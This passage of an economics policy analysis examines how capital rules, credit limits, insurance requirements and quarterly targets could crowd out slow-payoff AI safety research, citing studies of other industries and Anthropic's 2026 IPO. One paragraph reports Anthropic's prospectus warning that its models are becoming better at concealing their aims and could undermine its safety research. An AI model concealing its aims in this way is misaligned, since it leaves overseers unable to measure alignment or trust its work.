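A slow project can also fail because money runs out before it pays off. *Volatility and Growth* (Aghion, Angeletos and colleagues, 2009) compares an investment that pays off after one period with one that pays off after two. Between the two dates, the owner faces an unexpected bill of random size. Paying it preserves the long investment, and the owner later recovers the money with interest, so anybody who could borrow freely would pay. In the model, however, owners can borrow only up to a multiple of their current income. If the bill exceeds their own money plus what they can borrow, they lose the whole long investment.

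Owners know about this risk in advance, so they put less into long investments even when they have enough money to start them. The chance of losing the project reduces the expected return on a long investment, as a tax would. Short investments also bring in income in time to help pay the bill. The tighter the limit on borrowing, the smaller the share of investment that goes to long projects.

The two-project example shows how large the effect could be. The quick project finishes before any crisis can interrupt it. Suppose the slow project has a 10 percent chance of being ended by a cash shortage in each of the seven years before its final year. At a hurdle rate of 10 percent, the slow project's value today falls from 140 to 67, which is less than it costs. This calculation assumes that an interrupted project is worth nothing, which is extreme for research, since the project may leave behind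 papers, code and trained people. But a developer that disbands an interpretability team would probably need a long time to rebuild it.

This mechanism can also make a capital rule helpful. A developer with a large liquid reserve is less likely to cancel a project in a bad year, if the law lets it spend the reserve. If a reserve cut the yearly chance of interruption from 10 to 5 percent, the slow project would be worth 98 and the developer would fund it again. A reserve that must never fall below a fixed minimum doesn't offer this protection, and filling it takes money away from research.

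Aghion and colleagues find that when credit is unlimited, the share of investment that is long-term rises in a recession. Returns fall more on short-term investments than on long-term ones, because business will probably have recovered by the time the long-term ones pay off. A temporary rule that delayed new products could similarly shift a developer with plenty of cash toward slow projects, since quick ones would lose more of their value.

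### Spare chips and spare researchers

A cap on capability research alone would free chips for customers or safety research. In Jensen and colleagues' racing model, a similar cap slightly reduced safety compute, but developers in that model buy chips as they need them, so they have none left over. Anthropic, by contrast, must pay for most of its chips whether or not it uses them.

A developer would give up less by doing safety research, because the research would no longer compete with training runs for those chips. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue more generally that an employer can encourage a task that is hard to measure by restricting the tasks that compete with it. But customers would still compete for the spare chips, and if they took all of them, slow research might gain nothing.

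Researchers are harder to switch to serving customers than chips are. A person who designs training runs can't easily switch to answering customers' requests, but could work on a related safety problem. If shortages of staff and managers keep hurdle rates high, as Jagannathan and colleagues suggest, then freeing those people might help slow research more than freeing chips would.

Anthropic recently made a change of this kind voluntarily. It postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In the preceding months it had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from its training and inference teams, to safety and related work, and it was moving more than 100 others. This shows that capability staff can change jobs quickly, but not that a legal cap would have the same result, because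 Anthropic chose the delay to improve security and alignment. Outsiders also can't check the delay because only Anthropic knew the original date, as Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects. Many of the reassigned staff went to work on monitoring and safeguards, which is mostly quick-payoff work.

### More time for slow research

Slow research is useless if its results arrive after the systems they were meant to make safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AI development may need pacing so that society has "enough time" to prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the same reasoning, development may need pacing so that safety research has time to produce results.

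Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that AI advances enough to make an unfinished project useless. At a hurdle rate of 10 percent, the quick project is worth 82 and the slow one 60, so the developer drops the slow one. If a rule slows AI progress and cuts that chance to 5 percent, the quick project is worth 86 and the slow one 93. The developer then funds both and ranks the slow one higher.

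This benefit disappears if the rule also slows the safety project. If a cap on total compute doubled the slow project's length from eight years to sixteen, the project would be worth only 29, even with the lower yearly chance. Extra time is therefore most valuable for research that needs few chips. Under such a cap, a theorist could work at the same speed while capability research slowed down, so this kind of slow research could gain ground without receiving more money.

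Quick-payoff safety work may need more chips than theory does. AI Futures Project notes that some safety work uses a lot of compute, either for experiments or while a model is running, for instance to monitor what the model does. A compute cap would make all such work more expensive, however soon its results were due. The cap could therefore hurt theory less, but a shortage of money would give theorists no such advantage.

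### Research that needs the strongest models

Slow research doesn't always benefit when capability research slows down, because some slow projects can't begin until stronger models exist. Researchers who study human oversight of more capable systems can simulate the problem with today's models, but some failures may appear only in more capable ones. Stronger models can also do part of the research.

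The useful time for these projects starts when a model strong enough to study arrives and ends when a dangerous one does. Suppose the first would arrive in two years and the second in four. A rule that halved the pace throughout would move them to years four and eight, so researchers would have four years with the first model instead of two. But they would also start two years later, which a developer with a high hurdle rate would count against the project.

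Rules may not slow progress evenly, though. AI Futures Project expects that capping capability research at a fixed percentage of compute would add most of the extra time while AI was still relatively weak. It thinks extra time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and models are better at helping with safety research. A fixed limit would therefore help theorists who can start now more than researchers waiting for a stronger model.

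Limits on access to new models can hold up safety researchers too. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable successors. During the wait, safety and security researchers can use the model once the company has confirmed it is safe to run internally, according to Mynavi News.

### Developers who expect transformative AI soon

Developers may discount slow research heavily even without a rule. A 10 percent chance each year that the project becomes useless has almost the same effect as raising the hurdle rate from 10 to 22 percent. Even an 8 percent chance would make the slow project not worth its cost.

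Many people at frontier developers seem to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that could do most research and other skilled work itself, within a few years. A July 2026 letter with over 1,100 signatures said that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The AI Daily Brief. Amodei has since written that AI may be able to build its own successor "in the near future" (quoted in Tech Trenches).

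A developer with these expectations may have already cancelled its eight-year projects, or never started them. A capital rule or quarterly target would then have little slow research left to displace, and researchers who found no effect could wrongly conclude that such rules were harmless. The developer might also decide to wait because it expects AI to finish in months a project that would take people years. Or it might begin now because it thinks people will need the basic theory first to judge what the AI researchers produce.

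A rule that delayed transformative AI would make slow research more attractive to these developers, but only if they believed that the rule would last and would also hold back their rivals. If they expected a foreign competitor to build transformative AI just as soon anyway, their estimate of the time available would hardly change.

### Predictions by type of rule

The predictions in the table concern slow-payoff safety research at a single developer, compared with the same developer under no rule. They give the direction of the effect but not its size.

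| Rule | Predicted effect on slow-payoff safety research | Assumption the prediction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total compute | Less research that needs many chips; little change or a relative gain for theory | The cap binds, and the developer doesn't protect safety compute by serving fewer customers |
| Cap on compute for capability research | More | Some spare chips or staff go to slow safety research, and the regulator can prevent relabelling |
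| Compute threshold with testing and reporting duties | Somewhat less | The duties draw on the same staff and budget as slow research |
| Lasting limit on raising or borrowing money | Less | The developer has quick projects with high returns, or fears a crisis that would interrupt slow ones |
| Required reserve that the developer may spend in a crisis | Less while the reserve fills, more afterwards | A shortage of cash is a real threat to long projects |
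| Required reserve that the developer may never spend | Less | Money for the reserve comes partly out of research |
| Duty to report quarterly results | Somewhat less | Managers care about the current share price, and investors can't tell slow research from ordinary costs |
| Duty to meet a quarterly or annual target | Less, probably by more than under reporting alone | The target counts slow research as a cost, and missing it has serious consequences |

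## Evidence from other industries: capital rules and credit limits

Economists have studied what companies cut when banks stop lending or regulators demand more capital. These studies don't cover AI developers or separate slow research from quick research, but one compares long-lived and short-lived investments, and others track spending on research and development (R&D) or the patents it produces. In several of them, firms short of money shifted away from long-lived investments or research, while firms with other sources of money changed little.

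### When credit dries up

The clearest evidence comes from Spain, where the 2008 financial crisis reduced how much many firms could borrow. In *Survive Another Day*, Garicano and Steinwender (2016) used a survey of about 1,800 manufacturers a year from 2003 to 2010. They ranked the six kinds of investment in the survey by depreciation, the fraction of its value that an investment loses each year.

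Garicano and Steinwender compared six types of investment by the same firm in the same year. A firm with falling sales may cut everything, and this comparison removes the part of the cut common to all six types. After 2008, firms cut the longest-lived type by 17 percentage points more than the shortest-lived. Garicano and Steinwender interpreted this gap with a simplified version of the model in *Volatility and Growth*, where a cash crisis can interrupt a long project. In the simplified model, the gap is equivalent to an 11 percent tax on the longest-lived type.

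The last column of the table applies their estimate to each category.

| Investment | Yearly depreciation | Change in average spending, 2003–2007 to 2008–2010 | Extra cut compared with advertising, implied by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 60% | −21% | – |
| Computers and software | 30% | −38% | 3 points |
| R&D | 20% | −6% (not significant) | 7 points |
| Vehicles | 16% | +45% (not significant) | 9 points |
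| Machinery | 12% | −29% | 13 points |
| Furniture and office equipment | 10% | −10% (not significant) | 17 points |

The raw averages don't follow the pattern closely. Average R&D spending fell less than advertising, and the change was small enough to be chance. This may be because big spenders dominate the averages, whereas the estimate uses percentage changes within each firm, and because a government scheme subsidised new vehicles. Even so, the study is better evidence about machinery than about research. It also measures how long an investment lasts, not how long it takes to become useful. A machine may last ten years but is useful from the first week, while an interpretability project might produce nothing usable for eight years.

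The main alternative explanation is Spain's recession, which could have made firms wary of long investments even if they could still borrow. Garicano and Steinwender therefore looked at foreign-owned firms, which can usually get money from a parent company abroad. These firms showed no significant shift between long and short investments. For Spanish-owned firms alone, the estimate implies a gap of about 24 points. Firms that entered the crisis with a lot of short-term bank debt to renew also shifted more than others, even though their sales did not fall significantly more. The gap was absent before 2008 and became significant only in 2009, once the credit squeeze had fully spread. A shortage of credit therefore probably explains most of the shift.

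An 11 percent tax would not end every slow project. In the earlier example, the slow safety project cost 75 and was worth 140 at a hurdle rate of 10 percent. Taking 11 percent off its return lowers that value to 125, so the developer would still fund it. A credit squeeze as tight as the Spanish average would end only long projects that were barely worth funding, though some firms must have faced a much tighter one.

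*Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) used data on 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004 to compare how R&D moved over the business cycle at firms with easy and tight credit. At firms with easy credit, R&D investment rose when business was weak, as the theory in *Volatility and Growth* predicts for long-term investments. This pattern reversed at firms with tighter credit, and at the most constrained firms R&D fell sharply in recessions.

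The reversal appeared only in sectors that depend heavily on outside finance or own few tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, that a lender could take as security. Both descriptions fit a frontier developer that rents its chips. The comparison is imperfect because lenders may refuse a firm whose prospects are poor, and poor prospects are also a reason to cut research. But poor prospects would probably affect research in other sectors too, so credit is the likelier explanation. The result may still not carry over to capital rules, because a recession reduces sales as well as credit, whereas a capital rule could take effect in a boom.

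### When regulators raise capital requirements

In 2011 the European Banking Authority (EBA) unexpectedly told a group of banks to raise their capital from 5 to 9 percent of their risk-weighted assets. In each country, it started with the largest bank and worked down by size until it had covered half of the national banking sector. A medium-sized bank might therefore be on the list in a small country but not in a large one, which let researchers compare similar banks with and without the new requirement.

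A bank with 5 of capital and 100 of risk-weighted assets can reach a 9 percent capital ratio by raising another 4 of capital or by shrinking those assets to about 56. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2018), in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, found that banks facing higher requirements cut lending and shrank their assets instead of raising equity. Asset growth was 4 percentage points lower, and investment growth 6 points lower, at firms that relied heavily on these banks than at firms that relied on them less.

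Krzyzanowski and Walz (2021), in *Bank Regulation, Lending and Patenting*, used the same event to study innovation. They divided 200 firms in eight European countries into two groups by how much of their borrowing had come from the affected banks. From the following year, the more exposed firms applied for fewer patents than the others, but their patents were better by most measures. Later inventors cited them more often, the firms sought protection in more countries and withdrew fewer applications, and patent offices granted their patents sooner. One explanation is that firms with less money drop their least promising ideas first.

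The evidence for this is thin, although the result would be reassuring if AI developers behaved the same way. The sample is small because Krzyzanowski and Walz had to match firms across three databases, and three of the four quality results are significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimates are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. A fall in patenting within a year might also mean that firms stopped paying to patent inventions they already had, without reducing research.

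American evidence on quality points the other way. *Stress Tests, Entrepreneurship, and Innovation* compares US counties by the market share of banks that faced stress tests, which regulators use to check whether a bank has enough capital to survive a severe recession. It finds that patent applications by young firms fell more in counties where those banks had a larger share, and that the gap was wider when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them. This suggests that the decline wasn't confined to the least valuable patents, so a developer short of money can't be relied on to cut only its weakest safety projects. However, citations favour ideas that other inventors soon take up, so they are a poor measure of slow research.

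Some borrowers could turn to other lenders. Using Germany's credit register, Ongena and von Westernhagen found that insurers, some other finance companies and banks outside the EBA exercise expanded their corporate lending relative to the affected banks. This might have replaced only part of the lost credit, and Gropp and colleagues found that unaffected banks didn't fill the gap. Large companies generally have more alternatives. The University of Glasgow's *How Macroprudential Policies Shape Corporate Investment* describes European data in which tighter financial rules hurt smaller and financially weaker firms most and had much less effect on investment by large corporations.

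An AI developer subject to a capital rule would be in the same position as the banks, not their customers. The banks complied by shrinking whatever the rule measured, so the effect on a developer would depend on what determined its required capital. If that were training compute, the developer could comply by training smaller models. If it were total spending, cutting a safety project would lower the requirement just as cutting any other research project would.

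### Charges on long-term holdings

Solvency II, the EU's capital regime for insurers since 2016, comes closer to directly discouraging long investments. It requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive the worst year in 200. The capital charge on most shares is 39 to 49 percent of their value. Crowdfund Insider's *European Insurers Prefer Fixed Income Holdings Over Equities* (2026) reports that the fund manager Aberdeen Investments blames these charges for pushing insurers heavily toward bonds.

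Measuring risk over one year makes shares look dangerous even to an owner who can hold them for much longer. *Solvency II* (De Groen and Oliinyk, 2022), a study for the European Parliament, calculated returns on large American companies' shares from 1927 to 2021, with dividends reinvested. The worst single year lost 68 percent, but the worst 20-year period still gained about 2 percent a year. A capital rule for AI developers could be similarly biased against slow safety projects if it counted their costs in the current year but ignored any later reduction in risk.

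In a survey described in EUbusiness' *Survey shows Solvency II brings benefits but deters long-term business* (2018), 48 percent of the insurers surveyed said that Solvency II had led them to invest too little in shares, long-term bonds and similar assets. But insurers gain from lighter rules, so their answers are weak evidence unless their investments changed to match.

In July 2019, the EU introduced a capital charge of only 22 percent for shares that met its criteria for long-term holdings. If the old charge had been holding insurers back, they should have bought more shares. De Groen and Oliinyk examined quarterly data on EU insurers from late 2017 to the end of 2021 and concluded that the change had little or no effect. Shares made up around 7 percent of insurers' investments before the pandemic, excluding those held for policies whose value follows the market. That figure fell by almost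 one percentage point in early 2020, then rose by 1.5 to 2 points by the end of 2021, mainly because of the economic recovery.

The lower charge became available to all insurers at once, so the test had no unaffected group for comparison, and the pandemic began months later. The criteria were also hard to meet, so the result doesn't show that insurers would ignore a lower charge they could easily get. But De Groen and Oliinyk also attribute the weak response to most insurers already having much more capital than they needed. In 2021, about 90 percent had over 1.5 times the required amount. Capital charges mainly affect investment choices at insurers close to the minimum.

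Differences between insurers fit that explanation. Insurers with 2 to 2.5 times the required capital held about a fifth of their assets in shares, while those with 1 to 1.5 times held about a tenth. But cautious customers or a different line of business could explain part of the gap. Where policyholders bear most of the investment risk, insurers put about 45 percent of the money into shares, compared with 7 to 8 percent otherwise.

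Other studies disagree about how much the rules matter. CEPS's *Study on the drivers of investments in equity by insurers* used interviews and statistical analysis, and named capital rules, market conditions and accounting rules as the three main influences. *Potential drivers of insurers equity investments* (Jakubik and Turturescu, 2018) analysed periods before and after Solvency II began and found that economic conditions and each company's circumstances could explain changes in shareholdings. Insurers also did not retreat from long-term investments in general. *Did Insurers Become Risk-Loving During "Low-for-Long"?* (2022), an International Monetary Fund working paper, cites data showing that European insurers moved to slightly shorter government bonds but slightly longer corporate bonds between 2014 and 2018.

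### What a buffer takes from a developer's budget

A capital rule could cut an AI developer's research by a larger percentage than it takes from the total budget, because much of that budget is committed in advance. Suppose a developer has $30 billion to spend this year, with $22 billion committed to compute contracts, and a new law requires it to set aside a $3 billion buffer. The buffer is 10 percent of the budget but 37.5 percent of the $8 billion that managers can still allocate. If they cut everything funded from that $8 billion by the same proportion, a team doing slow-payoff research on a $200 million budget would lose $75 million.

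The cut would affect salaries before chips, because the developer has to pay for its contracted chips anyway. A safety team might keep its chip time but lose some of the people who use it.

The first year would probably be the hardest. If the budget, the contracts and the required buffer all grew by half the next year, the developer would have $12 billion left after paying for compute and would need to add $1.5 billion of it, or 12.5 percent, to the buffer.

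The developer could also sell $3 billion of new shares without cutting its research budget. If shareholders expect a return of 10 percent and the buffer earns 4 percent in safe assets, holding it costs $180 million a year. That is about 2 percent of the $8 billion, compared with 37.5 percent if the whole buffer comes out of this year's spending. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on whether the developer can raise equity on reasonable terms. A legal limit on raising money would remove this option, which makes it the more worrying kind of capital rule for slow research.

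Insurance would be a yearly cost instead of a fund that the developer keeps. If insurance replaced the buffer, a $500 million premium would take about 6 percent of the $8 billion every year. The developer could lower that cost if its insurer charged less for safer models.

### Making developers pay for the harm they cause

The main argument for capital and insurance requirements is that they would make safety research more valuable to the companies that fund it. The economist Steven Shavell described the underlying problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent accidents that would cause more damage than it could pay for.

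Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and its models could cause a disaster costing $500 billion. A safety project that lowers the chance of the disaster by one percentage point saves society $5 billion on average but saves the developer only $0.5 billion. If the project costs $1 billion, the developer will turn it down. Now suppose the law requires $200 billion of insurance and the premium accurately reflects the risk. The project would lower the premium by about $2 billion, so the developer would fund it. Jensen and colleagues find a similar pattern in their racing model, where developers with more to lose from a disaster put a larger share of their compute into safety.

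In this example, a $3 billion buffer would do much less. Even if it added the full $3 billion to the developer's assets, the project would save the developer $0.53 billion instead of $0.5 billion. A small buffer could therefore take money from research while adding very little to the incentive to be safe.

Several proposals would require insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, but the European Commission left this requirement out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for compulsory insurance and for punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout recommends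 compulsory insurance for developers of frontier models, based on the rules for nuclear power. He expects insurers to act partly as regulators because their own money would be at stake.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic would benefit from avoiding an expensive insurance requirement, but it is also legally required to describe its risks accurately to investors. If cover is limited, a government could require only as much as insurers can sell. The worst disasters, which much slow-payoff safety research is meant to prevent, would then remain mostly uninsured.

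Even a well-funded insurer might reward quick-payoff safety work over slow research. Companies usually renew liability cover every year, and an insurer would base the premium on what it could inspect, such as misuse filters, security and test results. An interpretability project that might reduce risk in eight years would not lower next year's premium. A developer would count the later savings only if it expected to need cover for many years and used a fairly low hurdle rate. Requiring insurance could therefore raise total safety spending while reducing the share that goes to slow research.

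### Developers with plenty of equity

The best-funded frontier developers currently look more like the firms that changed little in these studies. Those Spanish firms with foreign parents and insurers with large capital cushions had money available when others did not. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026, which is 27 times the $3 billion buffer in the example. A modest buffer would probably have little effect on slow-payoff safety research at such a developer.

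Smaller developers could find the same rule much harder to meet. A company that can't easily sell shares would have to build its buffer by cutting current spending or by borrowing from lenders who may expect to recover little if it failed. It would resemble the constrained French firms, and its research could be at risk even if the rule was written with much richer companies in mind.

Large developers could also lose their advantage. Anthropic's fixed payments under its ten-year infrastructure plan average roughly $41 billion a year. Its revenue can cover those payments while sales keep growing. If sales fell short of expectations, investors would probably pay less for new shares just as the company needed to sell them, and a capital requirement would increase the amount it had to raise.

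It is harder to judge whether managers would treat slow safety research like the investments in these studies. Companies expect to profit from machinery and most R&D, while much of the benefit of safety research goes to people outside the company, so a developer under pressure might cut it sooner. But safety research uses only a small part of Anthropic's research compute, so cancelling the slow part would free little money, and researchers who joined because of that work might leave.

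## Evidence on short-term financial targets, from other industries and from AI developers selling shares

A developer with plenty of cash can easily meet a modest capital rule, but its managers might still cut slow-payoff research to improve its next financial results. Economists have surveyed executives about this temptation and studied how companies responded when governments changed reporting or tax rules. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 adds a case from the AI industry, but it happened only a few weeks ago.

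### What executives would cut to meet a target

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked 401 financial executives what their companies might do if they looked likely to miss an earnings target near the end of a quarter. Eighty percent said they would cut discretionary spending such as R&D, advertising and maintenance. Only 8 percent said they would change an accounting assumption, which would cost the business nothing. *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that this preference for real cuts surprised the researchers. But the survey took place in late 2003, soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when executives had good reason to avoid adjusting the accounts, or at least to avoid admitting that they would.

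Graham and colleagues found that 55 percent of the executives they surveyed would avoid starting a very valuable project if it meant missing the current quarter's forecast. To keep earnings smooth, 78 percent would sacrifice some economic value. Most of them would accept only a small sacrifice, but about a quarter of all respondents would accept a moderate one and 2 percent a large one. The executives said they would do this because share prices fall sharply after a missed target.

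The survey measures what executives say they would do. It doesn't separate research from other discretionary spending, so an executive who would cut only advertising still counts among the 80 percent. It also doesn't measure how much each company would cut.

Brian Bushee's *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (1998) is better evidence of what companies do. Bushee selected US companies whose profit before R&D had fallen by so little that a cut in R&D could restore the previous year's earnings. Managers were less likely to make that cut when institutions such as pension funds held more of the shares, but more likely to make it when institutions that traded frequently held a large fraction of them. The same earnings target may therefore harm research more at a company whose shareholders trade frequently.

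### Does reporting more often reduce investment?

Studies from two countries give conflicting evidence on whether requiring companies to report results affects their investment when there is no target to meet. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam studied American companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. Because the companies did this at different times, the researchers could compare those that had just increased their reporting with similar ones that hadn't. Investment in fixed assets fell substantially at companies that began reporting more often. The researchers considered other explanations and concluded that short-sighted management fitted the evidence best.

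*Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* (2020), by Renhui Fu, Kraft and colleagues, looked at patents, which are closer to research than fixed assets are. It found that companies produced less innovation after they began reporting more often. Other companies in the same industry produced more, perhaps because they learned from what their competitors disclosed.

British evidence, however, suggests that requiring more frequent reports doesn't reduce investment. From 2007 to 2014, the UK required listed companies to publish updates between their half-yearly accounts. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017), by Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal, found no material change in companies' investment, including R&D, when the requirement began. Investment didn't rise when the requirement ended either, but fewer than 10 percent of companies had stopped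 publishing the updates by the end of 2015, so there was little change in reporting to study.

The most likely reason for the difference is that American quarterly reports contained earnings, whereas a British company could comply by describing its business without giving a profit figure. British managers therefore often had no new number to improve. The American study also includes companies that had previously reported only once a year, while British companies already published half-yearly accounts. Investors in the 1950s also had few other sources of information, but by 2007 they could follow a large company through analysts and its own announcements.

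The British study could also have missed a moderate effect, because the requirement began just before the 2008 financial crisis, which affected investment everywhere, and many companies already reported quarterly. The studies suggest that a duty to publish quarterly profits might reduce slow-payoff research at an AI developer, but a duty to describe its research in words probably wouldn't.

American policy has been moving toward less frequent reporting. In September 2025 President Trump called for companies to report every six months, and Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said the agency would propose letting them choose. If American companies behaved like British ones, most would keep reporting every quarter. Investors can also scrutinise quarterly figures that a company has no duty to publish, as they did with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue before its shares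 were on sale.

### Cancer trials that take too long

Reporting rules concern pressure from investors, but companies may neglect slow research even without that pressure. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found signs of this in cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 (*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, 2015).

A drug company usually has to show that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer. The trial can finish quickly if patients typically survive for only a few months, but it takes much longer if they survive for many years. The researchers describe a trial for advanced prostate cancer that took 3 years and one for early prostate cancer that took 18. Companies usually apply for a patent before trials begin, and the patent lasts for a fixed term, so a longer trial leaves fewer years to sell the drug without competition.

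Budish and his colleagues counted trials for each type and stage of cancer and found fewer trials where patients survived longer. When the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, research investment was about 9 percent lower. There were over 17,000 trials for cancers that had returned after treatment but fewer than 500 for preventing cancer.

The wait for trial results seems to explain much of this pattern. Companies might instead prefer to work on the deadliest cancers because patients need those drugs most, so the researchers looked at blood cancers. For these, regulators often accept a measure such as blood cell counts as early evidence that a drug works, which lets companies finish a trial without waiting to see how long patients live. Longer survival did not mean less research for these cancers. The link between survival time and research was also weaker for publicly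 funded trials than for privately funded ones.

The researchers estimated that American patients diagnosed with cancer in a single year lost 890,000 years of life because of this underinvestment. That figure depends on assumptions about how productive the missing research would have been, so it is less certain than the difference in the number of trials.

It is harder to say how much of the problem came from short-sighted managers. A patient company would also avoid an 18-year trial if its patent had only 20 years to run. AI safety research doesn't depend on patents in the same way, but waiting also reduces its reward, because new models may make the result obsolete.

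One possible remedy is to find an early measure that predicts the late result, as blood counts did. An interpretability project might measure whether researchers can find a flaw that colleagues have planted in a model. A manager or investor could then see progress years before anybody used the method to inspect a dangerous system. But the measure would need supporting evidence, like the evidence doctors had linking blood counts to survival, because an AI developer that rewarded researchers for finding planted flaws might get methods that worked only on planted flaws.

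### Changing the tax bill or the accounts

The United States recently made research more expensive in the short run without changing its long-run cost much. Until the end of 2021, a company could deduct all its research spending from taxable profit in the same year. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction over five years for American research and fifteen years for foreign research. The five-year period started halfway through the first year, so a company could deduct only 10 percent of its American research spending in that year.

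Suppose a company has $1 billion of revenue and spends $900 million on American research, with no other costs. Under the old rule it would have paid 21 percent tax on its $100 million profit, or $21 million. In the first year of the new rule it could deduct only $90 million of research, so it would have owed $191 million in tax, almost twice its actual profit.

The company would deduct the remaining $810 million in later years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the delay adds about 4 cents to the cost of each dollar of research, but it raises the first year's tax bill by 19 cents per dollar. A company that could borrow freely should therefore have reduced its research only slightly, if at all, while a company short of cash might have had to cut much more.

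In *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, Mary Cowx, Rebecca Lester and Michelle Nessa found that affected companies' cash tax payments rose by about 12 percentage points of pre-tax income. Research-intensive companies cut R&D by roughly $12 billion in the first year. Inflation and rising interest rates also strained research budgets in 2022, so the tax rule may not have caused the whole fall. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for American research, starting with the 2025 tax year, but kept the fifteen-year rule for foreign research.

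This episode is better evidence about cash shortages than about earnings targets. The new tax rule barely changed the profits companies reported to investors, because accountants record a tax deduction due in later years as an asset. A cash-flow target for AI developers could have a similar effect, because it would also make the timing of payments matter more than their total cost.

An older accounting change did the reverse, altering reported profits but not cash. Before 1975, some American companies treated research as an asset and deducted its cost from profit gradually, but a new standard then required them to deduct it at once. Bertrand Horwitz and Richard Kolodny (1980) found that small technology companies affected by the change cut their R&D. If they did so because of the standard, they gave up research solely to make their accounts look better. John Elliott and colleagues (1984)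 replicated the study but raised doubts about that explanation, because the affected companies had also been in weaker financial condition than the others.

### Anthropic sells its shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company priced them at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares opened 34 percent higher and later lost some of that gain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Chip makers and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

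Its first accounts as a company on its way to the stock market illustrate how much depends on the choice of financial metric.

| Measure | Period in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | First half | $3.9 billion gained |
| Operating profit | Second quarter | $974 million profit |
| Operating profit | Third quarter | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs | Third quarter | 11% of revenue |
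| Net income | Third quarter | $23.29 billion loss |

The Tech Portal took its figures from Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November, and thezvi gives the cash flow and adjusted margin. The huge net loss mainly reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. That rise took no cash out of the company. A law requiring positive net income would therefore have penalized Anthropic because investors thought it was worth more. The company would have comfortably met a cash-flow target in the first half of the year.

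The operating loss was only about 3 percent of third-quarter revenue, so a modest cut in costs would have turned it into a profit. Cutting safety research alone would not have been enough. If it used 6 percent of research compute throughout the first half of the year, as it did in the sample week in July, that compute cost under $200 million a quarter. A manager determined to report a profit would have had to cut other spending too, but could have spread small cuts across several departments, including those doing slow safety research.

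### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's draft prospectus from September describes several of the pressures that could reduce slow-payoff safety research. Wang and Soni, who reviewed it for Reuters, reported that the company considered the returns on its safety spending unclear. The company called this work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among compute, expensive staff and safety. It didn't disclose how much it spent on safety research.

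In the same draft, Anthropic said that new models increase its revenue by leading customers to use more of its services. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay at the frontier. Safety work that produces results quickly fits that schedule, but an eight-year project does not fit naturally. Delaying a release for safety reasons would also delay revenue.

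In the version of its S-1 filed publicly on 26 October, Anthropic said that its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline, because they have become better at concealing their aims. Investors would then have even less chance of telling useful safety research from wasted effort. The company also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News.

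These warnings should be discounted somewhat. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding those risks, and a statement that returns are uncertain doesn't mean managers intend to spend less. Still, Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate the conflict between safety and its release schedule while trying to sell shares.

### Founders, trustees and the power to say no

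Anthropic's shareholders can't easily force its managers to put profits first. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of others the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors legal room to fund safety research even when doing so reduces shareholders' returns, but it doesn't set a minimum budget for that research.

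The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace directors who refuse to. The seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder who stays has one vote on how to cast those votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A hostile investor can't outvote the founders, however many ordinary shares it buys.

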